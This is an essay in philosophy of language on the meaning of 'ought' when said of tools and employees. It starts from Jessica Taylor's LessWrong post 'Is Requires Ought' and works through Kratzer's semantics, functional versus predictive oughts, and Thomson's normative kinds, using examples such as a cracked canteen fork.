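# What "Ought" Means When Said of a Tool or an Employee

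## The claim about the fork and the employee

"Ought" is the ordinary English word for what is required, advisable or due. Philosophers study it as part of normativity, which covers standards, reasons and requirements, and they have mostly written about what people ought to do, believe or feel. But we also use the word for objects. A fork ought to hold food, a kettle ought to switch itself off, and a new tyre ought to last a few winters. Nobody thinks the tyre has an obligation to last, but it is less clear whether these sentences have anything in common with "you ought to keep your promise" beyond the word itself.

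Jessica Taylor, who writes about philosophy on the blog Unstable Ontology, posted the essay "Is Requires Ought" to the discussion forum LessWrong on 28 October 2019. Near the end, she writes that when she uses a fork as a tool, "I am applying an 'ought' to the fork", since she expects that it ought to work as something to eat with. She thinks using another person as a tool (an "employee" or "service worker") is similar, because the user gives commands and expects that the other person ought to follow them.

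In the essay as a whole, Taylor tries to show that nobody can back up a statement of fact without relying on at least one "ought". Taylor argues that someone who reflects on her own beliefs has to treat her eyes, her memory and ultimately herself as instruments with a job to do, and so has to accept that she ought to do that job.

Taken literally, the remark about the fork concerns the user: someone who picks up a fork to eat with applies an "ought" to it. It doesn't follow that the "ought" is true of the fork, just as a gambler's belief that a number is due at roulette doesn't make it due. The verb "expect" can also express either a forecast or a demand, and Taylor's wording allows both readings. Finally, the comparison between forks and people rests on the word "similar", although an employee, unlike a fork, has a contract, time off and possibly objections to the command.

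### The dispute in the comments

The essay drew 61 comments, and many of the commenters doubted that "ought" was the right word. The bluntest objection came from a reader who argued that a cat's brain builds a useful map of the world without the cat ever worrying about what it ought to do. One could credit the cat with "implicit" oughts, the reader said, but one could do the same for a rock, and neither would help anyone predict anything new. The reader called the "ought" that Taylor applied to the fork "so contrived that it could just as easily apply to a rock".

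Taylor accepted the example of the rock, replying that the claim does apply if she is treating the rock as a tool, and that this was her point. She gave two answers to the complaint that talk of oughts makes no difference to what anyone should expect to see. The first was that whoever holds that people should discuss only what changes their predictions is already making an ought claim. The second was that talk of oughts does lead to a prediction, because nobody can justifiably believe that she has checked a mathematical proof unless she followed some oughts in checking it. The first answer is neat, but it doesn't support the claim about the fork, because a critic can hold firm views about how people ought to argue and still deny that there are any oughts about cutlery. The proof example is stronger, but it concerns a person who is trying to get something right, and a fork isn't trying to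 do anything.

A second reader asked Taylor to "taboo" the word "ought", which on the forum means restating a claim without the troublesome term, and offered versions of both her sentences that mention only what the user expects and wants. Taylor answered that the expectation concerns the thing's function, or how it works for some purpose. She thought this could probably be restated at greater length without the word "function", but that doing so would be difficult in practice. Her answer makes the meaning of "ought" depend on what a function is. If a fork's function is just what its users want from it, the reader's versions are complete. Otherwise they leave something out, and Taylor would need to explain what it is.

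In response to the remark about cats, a third reader wrote that a kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils, although it has no awareness of any norm. This reader thinks a system can follow norms in the sense that an observer can interpret it as following them. Taylor had been more cautious about the cats. She said they probably aren't reflective agents, meaning agents that can ask whether their own beliefs and actions are justified, so her argument probably doesn't apply to them. The two positions are compatible, but on the third reader's view an "ought" can hold of a very large class of things, most of which Taylor doesn't need for her main argument.

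Elsewhere in the thread, Taylor gave a further explanation of the word. She proposed that an agent believes "I should do X" exactly when it has a set-point of making it true that it does X. A set-point is a value that a system acts to maintain, like the temperature on a thermostat; she took the idea, loosely, from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. This explanation fits the person checking a proof rather well. It can't apply to the fork, because a fork maintains nothing. At most, the diner has a set-point that includes the food staying on the fork. So the "ought" in Taylor's example is about the diner's state of mind if the word means a set-point, and about the fork's job if it has to do with function. The two accounts may amount to much the same thing for people who are trying to do their job well, but they differ for forks.

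Unsurprisingly, some readers could not tell which "ought" they were arguing about. One complained that the essay's opening left it unclear whether Taylor meant a moral "ought", and thought this was a main source of the confusion. Another disagreed with the thesis but added that, if it were right, it would show that there are two importantly different kinds of ought claim, because the old distinction between "is" and "ought" had proved too useful to throw away. There are probably more than two kinds.

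### Four kinds of "ought"

A canteen has a fork with a cracked handle. It looks like any other fork but will probably snap on anything firmer than rice. The same canteen has a worker whose manager has told her to serve lunch at noon.

When people on a platform say "the train ought to be here by now", they mean that this would be likely or normal, given the timetable and how trains usually run. This is the predictive "ought", which linguists more often call "epistemic". It doesn't imply that the train has any obligation, and a passenger who learns that the line has flooded no longer has grounds to say it, at least as a forecast.

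"A fork ought to hold food" can be a prediction too, but it usually states what a fork must do to perform its function. This is the functional "ought". The cracked fork shows how the two uses differ. Nobody who has seen its handle predicts that it will survive a piece of beef, yet when it breaks, the diner says that it ought to have held. She means that the fork failed to perform its function, not that her prediction was wrong.

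An instrumental ought concerns the means to an end, as in "to eat soup you ought to use a spoon". It applies to the eater and leaves open whether the eater should want soup. Maarten Franssen, in the encyclopedia entry *Technical Functions*, gives the example "This is a good knife to kill Mrs. Robinson with", which may be true. Someone set on the murder would choose well in picking that knife, but everyone still has reason to prevent the murder. Franssen also observes that people readily transfer judgments about using a thing to the thing itself. Opening a paint can with a Phillips screwdriver is a mistake, though hardly a moral one, and people who make such judgments can easily go on to say that a tool works well or badly, or that it ought to do something. If this transfer fully explains the functional ought, then the functional ought may be an instrumental one that has been moved from the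 user to the tool.

The last kind of "ought" is reason-giving, as in "you ought to keep your promise". It gives the one it applies to a reason to act, whatever function or role anyone has assigned them. Moral oughts are the usual examples, but the "ought" in "you ought to see a doctor about that" is often reason-giving too.

All four senses of "ought" apply to the canteen worker, which makes them easy to confuse in her case. The regulars think lunch ought to be out by noon because they have never known her to be late. The manager thinks so because the post exists to serve lunch at noon. To be ready in time, she ought to have the ovens on by eleven. She also very likely has a reason to serve at noon, since she agreed to do the job and there are hungry people in the queue. Now suppose that at ten to twelve she finds that the chicken has gone off. Her record of punctuality and her job description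 haven't changed, but she ought not to serve the chicken.

A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A fork holds food, and it also reflects light and rattles when someone opens the drawer, but of these only failing to hold food would make it a worse fork. Any theory of functions has to explain that difference, and the functional "ought" is only as defensible as the explanation.

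To describe the kettle, we also need to distinguish conforming to a norm from following it. Something conforms to a norm if it behaves as the norm requires, whatever the cause. It follows the norm if it behaves that way because of the norm. If the canteen worker never heard the manager's instruction and puts lunch out at noon only because the delivery van comes at half past eleven, she conforms to the instruction but doesn't follow it. A colleague who looks at the clock, remembers the instruction and starts serving is following it, though customers at the counter would see no difference between the two.

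The difference matters a great deal for some norms. Galoob and Hill (2014) take the terms from *Explaining Norms*, by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues. In *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance*, they point out that a person can comply with certain norms only if the norm, or a broader commitment that involves it, plays a part in her deliberation. A judge who is required to decide on the evidence does not comply if she tosses a coin, even if the coin gives the right verdict.

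Philosophers disagree about how much awareness acting "because of the norm" requires. Patrizio Lo Presti recalls that Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle both used an infinite regress to argue that knowing how to act correctly is not the same as knowing that a rule applies. If they were right, a person can act correctly without having a rule in mind, and it becomes harder to exclude the kettle merely because it doesn't have one in mind either. The kettle does switch off because somebody built it to meet a standard, though this may not be the right sort of "because."

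### What there is to settle

The title of Taylor's essay alludes to a passage in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that writers on morals begin by stating what is and is not the case, then suddenly draw conclusions about what ought and ought not to be. He asked for an explanation of this step. Later philosophers turned his remark into the principle that purely factual premises never yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Scholars still disagree about whether Hume meant this or was asking where moral ideas come from.

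Taylor isn't trying to get across this gap in the direction that the principle forbids. She goes the other way, from an "is" back to the "ought" on which she thinks it rests, and she grants that her argument does not show that every "ought" derives from an "is". The fork is awkward for the principle all the same. "This is a fork" looks like as plain a fact as one could ask for, and "it ought to hold food" seems to follow with no help from anywhere. Either "fork" was never a purely factual word, or the "ought" in the conclusion isn't the kind that worried Hume. (The predictive ought certainly isn't: from rain one may conclude that the streets ought to be wet, and moral philosophy can look on calmly.)

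We can ask whether the sentence "this fork ought to hold food" makes sense, whether it can be true, what would make it true, and whether its truth would give anyone a reason to do something.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. "Forks ought to hum" makes sense but is false. "A thumbscrew ought to hurt" is true as a functional "ought", yet it gives nobody a reason to hurt anyone. Some of the disagreement under Taylor's essay seems to come from people answering different questions. The reader who wanted the word gone was asking what the sentence means. The one with the rock was asking, in effect, whether an "ought" that anyone can confer on an object by picking it up has any truth beyond that act. Those who wondered whether it was a moral "ought" wanted to know whether it gave them a reason to act.

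Metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what could make them true, has a large literature on that last worry. Stephen Finlay (2024) discusses its contrast between "robust" and "merely formal" normativity. Roughly, any standard has the merely formal kind, including the rules of chess, a club's dress code, and a manufacturer's specification for forks. People hope morality has the robust kind, which binds a person even if she stops caring about the standard. Finlay is pessimistic about the debate. He compares it to a wheel on which philosophers repeat the same moves for one term after another ("ought", "value", "reasons", "authority"), and he blames an ambiguity that runs through all normative language. If he is right, replacing "ought" with another normative word won't show whether the fork's "ought" is binding, because the same doubt will arise about the replacement.

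With the cracked fork, an "ought" that binds would have to bind a person. That person might be the diner, who should take another fork, or someone in the kitchen, who should throw this one out. It might also be the manufacturer. Franssen notes that someone who says a product ought to work may mean that she has a right to a working product, because the maker or seller promised one. The canteen worker is harder to treat this way, because she has the function and is also someone an "ought" could bind.

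## What "ought" and "expect" mean when said of things

Whether "this fork ought to hold food" makes sense is partly a question about English, and linguists have an account of "ought" detailed enough to answer it. *Deontic Modal Expressions* (Dowell 2025) gives an example of what such an account has to explain. A colleague is looking for Sobel on a Tuesday afternoon, when Sobel is usually in his office. You say, "He ought to be in his office," meaning that he probably is. You both knock and find the room empty, although these are his office hours. You say the same thing again, but now you mean that his commitments to his students require him to be there.

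The linguist Angelika Kratzer explained how one word can have both uses. She began with "must" and "can" in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) and gave a revised statement of the theory in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012). Linguists generally treat her theory as the standard account.

### Kratzer's account

The possible situations that fit some body of facts can be ranked against a list of standards or assumptions. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every top-ranked situation.

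Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, a survey of the words we use for rules, goals and desires, gives the usual definition of the ranking. Call the list g. A situation u ranks at least as high as a situation v if u makes true everything on the list that v makes true:

{p in g : p is true in v} ⊆ {p in g : p is true in u}

The top-ranked situations are the ones with no other situation ranked strictly above them. Kaufmann assumes for simplicity that there are always some. Two situations can't be ranked against each other if each makes something on the list true that the other doesn't.

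A claim about what ought to happen or has to happen can be false because of either the facts or the list. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives the example of Robin, who has double-parked and therefore has to pay a fine. That claim could be false because Robin didn't double-park, or because the traffic bylaws don't require a fine. In Sobel's case, when you guess where he is, the facts are what you know and the list contains what usually happens, but when you complain about him, the facts are his circumstances and the list contains his commitments. The conversation determines which facts and which list apply, while the meaning of "ought" stays the same. The philosopher John Broome, in *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?* (2016), compares this to the pronoun "she", which refers to different people on different occasions but isn't ambiguous.

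### The cracked fork

A diner in the canteen has speared a piece of beef with the cracked fork and is about to lift it. The handle could snap (Snap), or it could stay intact while the beef either reaches her mouth (Hold) or slides off the tines (Slip). We want to know whether the fork ought to hold the beef, which it does only in Hold.

Suppose we rank these outcomes by what is normal. It might be normal that cracked handles snap under a firm load, and that food stays on the tines as long as the handle is in one piece. Both are true in Snap, only the second is true in Hold, and neither is true in Slip, so Snap ranks highest. The fork doesn't hold the beef in Snap, so "the fork ought to hold the beef" is false in the predictive sense. The same ranking makes "the fork ought to snap" true, and someone who had seen the handle might well say so.

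For the functional "ought", we change only the list and rank the outcomes by what the fork is for. The list now has one item, that the fork carries food to the mouth. Only Hold makes this true, so the fork holds the beef in the top-ranked outcome and the functional "ought" is true.

The example works because the facts leave open whether the handle will hold. Suppose we add enough detail about the depth of the crack and the strength of the material to guarantee that it snaps. This rules out Hold and Slip. Snap is then trivially the best situation by the standard of what forks are for, and "the fork ought to snap" becomes true as a functional ought, which is clearly the wrong result. To avoid it, we have to leave out some of the facts that guarantee the snap. Kratzer's account permits this, because words for rules and goals can draw on a selection of the facts, but Kaufmann mentions the choice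 of facts as a standing difficulty. For the fork, the natural policy is to leave out its defects. But a crack is a defect only if it interferes with what the thing is for, so we need to know the fork's function to choose the facts as well as to rank the outcomes.

We can also tell the two uses apart by whether their "oughts" can be combined. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, argues that compatible "oughts" can be combined when they concern rules or duties, but not when they concern likelihood. Suppose the canteen buys a hundred new forks of a make of which one in a hundred breaks within a year. We can predict that any single fork ought to last the year. But the chance that all hundred will last is only about 37 per cent, so "they all ought to last the year" is a bad prediction. The functional "ought" seems to behave like the "ought" of rules: if each fork ought to hold food, they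 all ought to. On Kratzer's account, "oughts" can be combined whatever the ranking, because if p and q each hold in all the top-ranked situations, they hold there together. Her account is therefore right about the functional "ought" but has trouble with the predictive one. Boylan's remedy still gives both uses one meaning. He proposes, roughly, that an "ought" claim is true if it follows from at least one of the best partial answers to some question in the background.

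Logicians can give the two meanings separate symbols. The formal language in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, has one basic symbol for what is normally so and another for what is obligatory. English uses "ought" for both, so two people can use the word in different senses.

The choice of "ought" over "must" also matters when people talk about forks. "The fork ought to hold, but it won't" makes sense, whereas "the fork must hold, but it won't" sounds like despair or a contradiction. On Silk's account in *Weak and strong necessity modals* (2022), someone can accept that p ought to be so while leaving open whether the norms or expectations that actually apply make p necessary, but she can't leave that open if she accepts that p must be so. If Silk is right, "ought" is well suited to things that may be broken.

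### Ends, means and the A train

An instrumental ought is usually stated with an end, as in "if you want to eat soup, you ought to use a spoon". Kratzer treats an "if" clause as a further limit on which situations count. Broome illustrates this with "if you spill wine, you ought to spill white wine". The best situations overall are those where you spill nothing, but the "if" clause excludes them. Among the rest, the best are those where the wine is white, so the sentence is true on this analysis, which is the right result.

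This treatment goes wrong with wants. Kaufmann discusses a much-used example, "if you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train", and we can suppose that no other practical route exists. The "if" clause limits us to situations where you want to go to Harlem, which we rank by your goals. But perhaps you also want to be in Hoboken this afternoon, where the A train doesn't go. Situations where you reach Harlem and situations where you reach Hoboken each satisfy one goal, so neither kind ranks above the other. You take the A train in only some of the top-ranked situations, so the account makes the sentence false. Yet anyone giving directions would call it true regardless of your plans for Hoboken.

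On this account, an extra goal can also make a false sentence come out true. Suppose two routes to Harlem are equally good, but the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, whom you would love to meet, is on the A train. You then take the A train in all the top-ranked situations, so the account makes it true that to get to Harlem you have to take the A train, even though the other route would also get you there.

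The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou proposed a repair in 2006, which Kaufmann sets out. They give the modal verb an extra slot for the end under discussion. "To reach the end, you have to do Y" is true if you do Y in all the situations where you reach the end. "To reach the end, you ought to do Y" is true if you do Y in the best of those situations, and your other goals may help determine which are best. For example, nobody has to use a spoon to eat soup, because people can drink it from the bowl, but you probably use one in the situations where you eat the soup and keep your shirt clean.

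Kaufmann points out that the repair gives up the single meaning that made Kratzer's account attractive, because words about goals now have a slot that words about rules lack. The repair also does not guarantee that Y is a means to the end. For example, the definition makes "To catch the five o'clock train, you have to breathe" true. Von Fintel and Iatridou accept that the sentence is true but consider it unhelpful.

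In *Oughts and Ends* (2009), Stephen Finlay goes further in trying to keep one meaning, taking the predictive "ought" as basic. On his account, "it ought to be that p" means, roughly, that p is more likely than any relevant alternative, given the circumstances. An instrumental "ought" has the same meaning, with the end added to the circumstances. But what you ought to do in order to eat soup doesn't depend on what you are likely to do, so Finlay first treats every option as equally likely and then supposes that the end has come about.

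If we start with even odds on which means someone used, and then learn that they succeeded, the most effective means is the most likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that a diner is equally likely to pick up a spoon or a fork, and that she manages to eat her soup nine times in ten with the spoon and once in ten with the fork. If we learn that she ate the soup, the probability that she used the spoon is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.9.

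Finlay's approach also works for ends that nobody should pursue. A man called Max wants to evade arrest, and to do so he ought to mingle with the crowd. It doesn't follow that he ought to mingle, because perhaps he ought to give himself up. On Finlay's view, the "ought" about mingling holds only relative to the supposition that Max gets away, so it doesn't settle what he should do.

The same treatment extends to the cracked fork. If the beef has reached the diner's mouth by fork, the handle is far more likely to have held than to have snapped. Relative to that supposition, even the cracked fork ought to hold. The functional "ought" would then be a predictive "ought" made under the supposition that the fork does its job. This reduction is appealing, but it still relies on the idea of the fork's job.

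Broome sets the predictive "ought" aside as rare and historically recent. Its earliest recorded examples date from the late seventeenth century, while other uses date from the eleventh and are still far more common. This is a difficulty for anyone who calls the predictive use basic, but Finlay's claim is about how the meanings are related, which a word's history doesn't settle.

### Does "ought" have a separate sense for agents?

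Some philosophers think no ranking of situations could capture the "ought" they care about. Mark Schroeder compares two sentences about a man called Larry. "Larry ought to buy a lottery ticket" would normally be advice, and on Schroeder's view it relates Larry to an action. "Larry ought to win the lottery" normally isn't advice, because Larry can't make himself win. It evaluates a state of affairs, and we can rephrase it as "it ought to be that Larry wins". Schroeder concludes that "ought" is ambiguous.

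Dowell lists the features Schroeder uses to identify the "ought" that relates an agent to an action. This "ought" is directly relevant to advice and settles what to do. People can deserve praise or blame for complying with it or failing to. It applies only to what is in the agent's power, and it is more closely tied to obligation than the evaluative "ought" is.

None of these marks applies to the fork. Nobody advises a fork or seriously blames it, and it has no decision to make that an "ought" could settle. The mark about power shows the difference most clearly, since the cracked fork ought to hold the beef even though it can't.

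Finlay counts Broome among those who think that "ought" sometimes relates an agent to an action. In his 2016 paper, Broome identifies a central sense of the word by its connection with intention. A rational person who believes that she herself ought to do something, and that it is up to her whether she does it, intends to do it. That sense of "ought" doesn't apply to forks either. If Schroeder and Broome are right, the manager who says that the canteen worker ought to serve lunch at noon may be using the word in a sense that never applies to a fork. Taylor's comparison between tools and employees would then need more support than the fact that we say "ought" of both.

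The case for a single meaning starts from grammar. Kaufmann gives several sentences in which a word for permission or requirement doesn't apply to a particular agent. "There may be up to five cars in the lot at one time" permits something, but "there" doesn't refer to anyone. "An Austrian must win the next race", said by someone counting Austria's medals, doesn't require any particular Austrian to win. In sentences like these, the word applies to a whole state of affairs. Kaufmann thinks we should treat such words the same way everywhere unless we find strong evidence for a second construction.

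Some evidence seems to count against a single meaning. If the governor shakes hands with the prisoner, the prisoner shakes hands with the governor. But "the governor may shake hands with the prisoner", heard as a permission, doesn't imply that the prisoner may shake hands with the governor. The permission seems to belong to the subject of the sentence. Defenders of a single meaning can reply that each sentence relies on a different list of rules, one for governors and one for prisoners. Another of Kaufmann's examples gives them some support. "For exactly two kids, the race has to end in a win" can mean that two sets of parents each demand a victory, although the children aren't the subject of "has to". If that reading is genuine, the grammatical subject doesn't determine whose rules count.

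Dowell attacks the list of marks directly. A woman at a racetrack knows Blue Blazer has usually beaten Exploder, and concludes that she ought to bet on Blue Blazer. A bystander who knows someone has drugged Blue Blazer can tell her she ought to bet on Exploder. The bystander's "ought" is the better advice, but given what the woman knows, she would be open to criticism for ignoring her own "ought", not the bystander's. So the marks can belong to incompatible "ought" claims, and Dowell prefers to speak of different uses of "ought" sentences rather than different "oughts".

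Broome also objects, independently of the ambiguity, that the ranking account implies that whatever is true in all the best situations ought to be true. You repay your debts only if no asteroid destroys the Earth first, but it hardly follows that you ought to prevent the asteroid. Broome suggests replacing the ranking with a list, for each situation, of the things you ought to do there. A similar problem arises with the cracked fork. It carries food to the mouth only in situations where the diner is alive, but nobody would say that, as far as the fork's function goes, the diner ought to be alive.

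Kaufmann says that linguists need to do more work before they can tell whether the philosophers' distinctions match anything in the grammar, and recent work is divided. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), for example, keeps the standard framework and counts the "ought" of goals among the words that rank possibilities as better or worse. Kaufmann also notes that in St'át'imcets, a Salish language, a modal word shows whether the speaker is talking about knowledge or about rules, but not whether she means "may" or "must". So not every language uses one word, as English does, for both a late train and a broken promise.

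Whether "ought" has one meaning or two matters little for the fork sentence, which makes sense either way. If there is one meaning, the sentence is an ordinary instance of it, and if there are two, the sentence uses the one that evaluates states of affairs. A second meaning would make a difference for the canteen worker.

### Expecting that, and expecting of

Taylor and the commenter who wanted her to drop the word "ought" both relied on the verb "expect", which has a similar range of meanings. A teacher can expect that half the class won't have done the reading and still expect the whole class to have done it. The first is a forecast and the second a demand, so she isn't contradicting herself. If her forecast is wrong, she should change her mind, but if a pupil doesn't meet her demand, she has no reason to change her mind and finds fault with the pupil instead.

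Grammar is only a rough guide to whether "expect" expresses a demand or a prediction. "Expect of" nearly always expresses a demand, but "expect that" can too. Nelson's signal before Trafalgar, "England expects that every man will do his duty", was a demand.

People also expect things of objects. In ordinary English, someone can say "I expected better of a kettle at that price" to find fault with the kettle, and often with the shop too.

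Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, offers three cases that help test whether this is more than a forecast. He uses them against philosophers who hold that only agents are subject to norms. Two of the cases concern the difference between predicting and evaluating.

When someone drops a pen, it ought to fall. It would be astonishing if it didn't, but that wouldn't make it a bad pen. If she tries to write with the pen and no ink comes out, she does judge it a bad pen, because it ought to have released ink. Now suppose a driver returns to his car and finds that he left the headlights on. They are glowing only dimly, so the battery must be low. He fully expects that the car won't start, even though it ought to.

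| What someone says | Predictive ought | Functional ought |
|---|---|---|
| "The pen ought to fall" (she has just let go of it) | true | false |
| "The pen ought to release ink" (she is starting to write) | true | true |
| "The car ought to start" (the battery is nearly flat) | false | true |

The dropped pen and the flat battery are opposite cases, which is what we should see if the two uses are independent. But one could dispute the verdict on the car. Finlay points out that someone with special insight into the future could say "it ought to rain today, but it won't". On his analysis, she means that rain is likely given the ordinary evidence, leaving out what she alone knows. Perhaps the driver is similarly setting the battery aside, and means that cars usually start when one turns the key. In that case his "ought" is predictive after all, but based on fewer facts.

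It can be true that a thing ought to work even if it usually fails. A pen chained to a post office counter will probably be dry, but "this pen ought to write" is still true of it. A critic could say that the speaker is thinking of pens in general, most of which do write. That reply is available for any object that belongs to a more reliable kind, but it looks less convincing each time it is used. It also doesn't explain why a dry pen is a bad pen, while a pen that didn't fall when dropped would only be a strange one.

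Vaesen's last case is a car that won't start because it is old and worn out. It is meant to answer a different objection, that an "ought" about a thing is really about its maker. If a new car explodes when the driver turns the ignition, the maker ought to have designed it better. But no designer has built a car that never wears out. The maker of the old car did everything that could reasonably be asked, and according to Vaesen the car still ought to start.

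This case is less convincing than the other two. The maker isn't at fault, but someone else might be. Perhaps the owner ought to have replaced the starter motor, or ought not to rely on this car to get to the airport. Vaesen says that his arguments may not be decisive. People also might not keep saying that a worn-out car ought to start. Quite a few would say "what do you expect, at its age?", which suggests that they demand less of the car as well as doubting that it will start.

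### Saying it without "ought"

The commenter replaced Taylor's sentence about the fork with one saying that the user tries to eat with it because she expects that if she does, "it will function like I expect eating utensils to function". For the employee, the commenter wrote that the user gives commands because she expects the person to follow them, and added in brackets that this is what she wants.

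This restatement adequately describes why people pick up forks, but it doesn't replace the "ought". A diner who has seen the crack in the fork's handle doesn't expect it to work like other eating utensils, so the restatement is false of her, yet she can still truly say that the fork ought to hold. The restatement also relies on functions, since it contains the word "function" twice and an eating utensil is by definition a thing for eating with.

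What a tool ought to do can differ from what people want it to do. Wants fit the diner's case better than predictions do, since she predicts that the fork will snap and wants it to hold. But she might also want it to turn into silver, and it isn't true that it ought to. A museum visitor can see that a thumbscrew with a stripped thread isn't working as it ought to, and be very glad that it isn't.

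Kratzer's account suggests a better restatement, "In every situation where the fork does what forks are for, it holds the food." This is true of the cracked fork and doesn't use "ought", so the commenter was right that the word can be removed. But the restatement still needs "what forks are for". Taylor said, without giving an argument, that "function" would be hard to remove, and she seems to have been right.

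The same thing happens with laws. Kaufmann reports an objection by the linguist Fabrice Nauze, who found that the Dutch rule on selling cigarettes uses the word "forbidden". If a ranking is to explain words like "may" and "ought", its list can't contain such words, or the explanation would be circular. So someone has to work backwards from the law to a plain description of what happens when everyone keeps it: nobody sells tobacco to a person under sixteen. We can do the same for a fork by rewriting the manufacturer's "the handle shall bear two kilograms" as "the handle bears two kilograms". The resulting list contains no "ought", but somebody chose it over every other list, and the semantics doesn't explain why it is the right one for forks.

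This also partly answers the complaint that the fork's "ought" could just as easily apply to a rock. There is no list of what a rock on a beach is for, so a speaker has no functional "ought" to assert. If someone picks it up to crack a walnut, there is such a list, and "that ought to do it" is a natural thing to say. A theory of functions has to decide whether one person's passing purpose is enough to give the rock a function.

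### What a true "ought" leaves undecided

The way people talk is decent evidence that sentences like "the car ought to start" make sense, that some of them are true, and that at least some of the true ones aren't predictions. Even without training in semantics, a driver with a flat battery can distinguish what the car ought to do from what they expect it to do. Ordinary usage is much weaker evidence about whether such an "ought" binds anyone, since a ranking can use any list of standards, even one based on the purpose of a thumbscrew.

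Broome illustrates the gap by separating rules from reasons. There is a rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, but he thinks nobody has a reason to obey it. In a restaurant, you have a reason to order the food you like, though no rule requires you to. He then imagines a friend at a cheese-tasting telling you that you ought to try one of the cheeses because you would love it. When you ask whether you really ought to, the friend replies that, as far as your health goes, you ought not. You already knew both of these things and were asking whether, given them, you ought to try the cheese. The friend has given you two "oughts", each relative to one consideration, but no answer that you could rationally act on.

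Broome thinks that such an answer, if there is one, has to come from studying reasons, not language. The diner with the cracked fork is in much the same position. Her fork ought to hold by the standard of what forks are for, and it ought to snap by the standard of what cracked things normally do. She may accept both claims and still wonder whether she ought to ask the canteen for another fork.

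## Where the standard for a tool comes from

"This fork ought to hold food" is true as a functional ought only if there is a standard for forks that this fork could fail. Calling that standard "what forks are for" implies that a fork must be able to fall short of it and still be a fork, but doesn't explain where the standard comes from.

Not every category can have defective members. In *Categories and Normativity*, Gorman calls a category "rigid" if anything that lacks a required feature isn't a member at all. Triangles, for example, can have any area, but a figure with four sides isn't a triangle, not even a poor one. The cracked fork can't do what forks are for, at least with beef, but people still consider it a fork.

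### "Good" and the noun it goes with

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach approached the matter through grammar, comparing "a red car" with "a good car". Suppose you can see that a distant object is red but not what it is, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together, you know that it is a red car. You could not find out that it is a good car by having one of you notice that it is good and the other that it is a car.

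Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" and "big" attributive, since a big flea isn't a big animal. The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned his distinction into a test in *Normativity* (2008). An adjective is predicative if "A is a such-and-such K" and "A is an L" together imply "A is a such-and-such L", whatever kinds K and L are. "Red" passes because a red car that is a Mercedes is a red Mercedes. "Good" fails because a good tennis player who also plays chess may not be a good chess player.

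One might conclude that "good" just means something different for each noun. Geach disagrees, and compares it to "the square of". No single number turns every number into its square when you multiply by it, but the phrase has one meaning, and once you pick a number its square is fixed. In the same way, once we know what a fork is, it is a matter of fact whether this one is good, and nobody's taste comes into it. Geach adds that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "hygrometer" means. (They measure humidity.)

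So the noun supplies the standard, at least for forks and hygrometers. Geach thinks that some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply one. "Stone" falls in between. We know what a stone is, and can tell whether this is the one we saw yesterday, but we can't work out from that what a good stone would be like. We still need to know which nouns supply a standard, and why.

### Kinds and defects

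Thomson answers that some kinds of thing determine what it is to be a good member of the kind. Finlay (2010) calls these "normative kinds" when he sets out her view in *Recent Work on Normativity*. Toasters and people are both normative kinds. Pebbles aren't, and without some special context it makes no sense to ask what a pebble ought to be like.

Thomson separates judgments about how good something is from judgments about what it ought to do, which she calls directives. The philosopher Richard Holton, summarising her view of directives for MIT News, said that a thing ought to do whatever it has to do not to be defective. A toaster that doesn't toast is defective, and so is an umbrella that lets the rain in. She thinks the same is true of human beings.

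This needs a further clause, because one thing can belong to several kinds with conflicting standards. Vossen (2011), in *On Thomson's Normativity*, reports that when they conflict, the "ought" of the more general kind eliminates the "ought" of the less general one. With that clause, the account comes to this. A thing ought to do V if

- it belongs to some kind K, and a K that doesn't do V is a defective K; and
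- it doesn't also belong to a more general kind whose members are defective if they do V.

The cracked fork meets both conditions. A fork that doesn't hold food is defective, and failing to hold food is not a defect for any wider kind, such as cutlery. So the fork ought to hold food, regardless of what anyone predicts or wants.

The example of a burglar shows the appeal of the second condition. A burglar who wakes the household is a defective burglar, but he is also a human being, and burgling houses is presumably a defect in a human being. If so, it isn't true that he ought to creep up the stairs.

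Vossen objects that eliminating the narrower "ought" gives results that clash with our intuitions and undermines other parts of Thomson's analysis. He would keep both "oughts" and use the relations between kinds to explain why one has more weight. He is writing about ethics, but tools also raise a problem for Thomson's rule that the more general kind takes priority. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, mentions that knives for slitting the pages of an uncut book have to be rather blunt. A paper knife is a knife, and a blunt knife is a defective knife, so Thomson's rule implies that the paper knife ought to be sharp. But a sharp knife can cut into the pages it is meant to separate.

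Thomson could reply that bluntness is a defect only in some knives, such as kitchen knives. That seems right, but then there is very little that a knife ought to be simply as a knife, and we have to ask what each sort is for. Franssen similarly thinks it may be ill-posed to ask whether a good bread knife is also a good knife, full stop.

Gideon Rosen raised a different difficulty at the conference. Suppose a warning light comes on in a car because the ignition system is faulty. In one sense the light ought to be on, because it is meant to signal a fault, but in another sense it ought not to be on, because the system ought not to be faulty. The light has no defect, so the second "ought" can't come from what a light must do to avoid being defective. Rosen concluded that there is more to "ought" than Thomson allows. I don't think this is a serious problem for her account, because she accepts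 that the word has other uses, including one about which states of the world would be better. But it does mean we can't infer a thing's own standard from every true "ought" about it.

The larger worry is that "defective" makes Thomson's account circular if a defective fork is just a fork that doesn't do what it ought. We need an independent way to say what counts as a defect, and for tools the natural place to look is their function.

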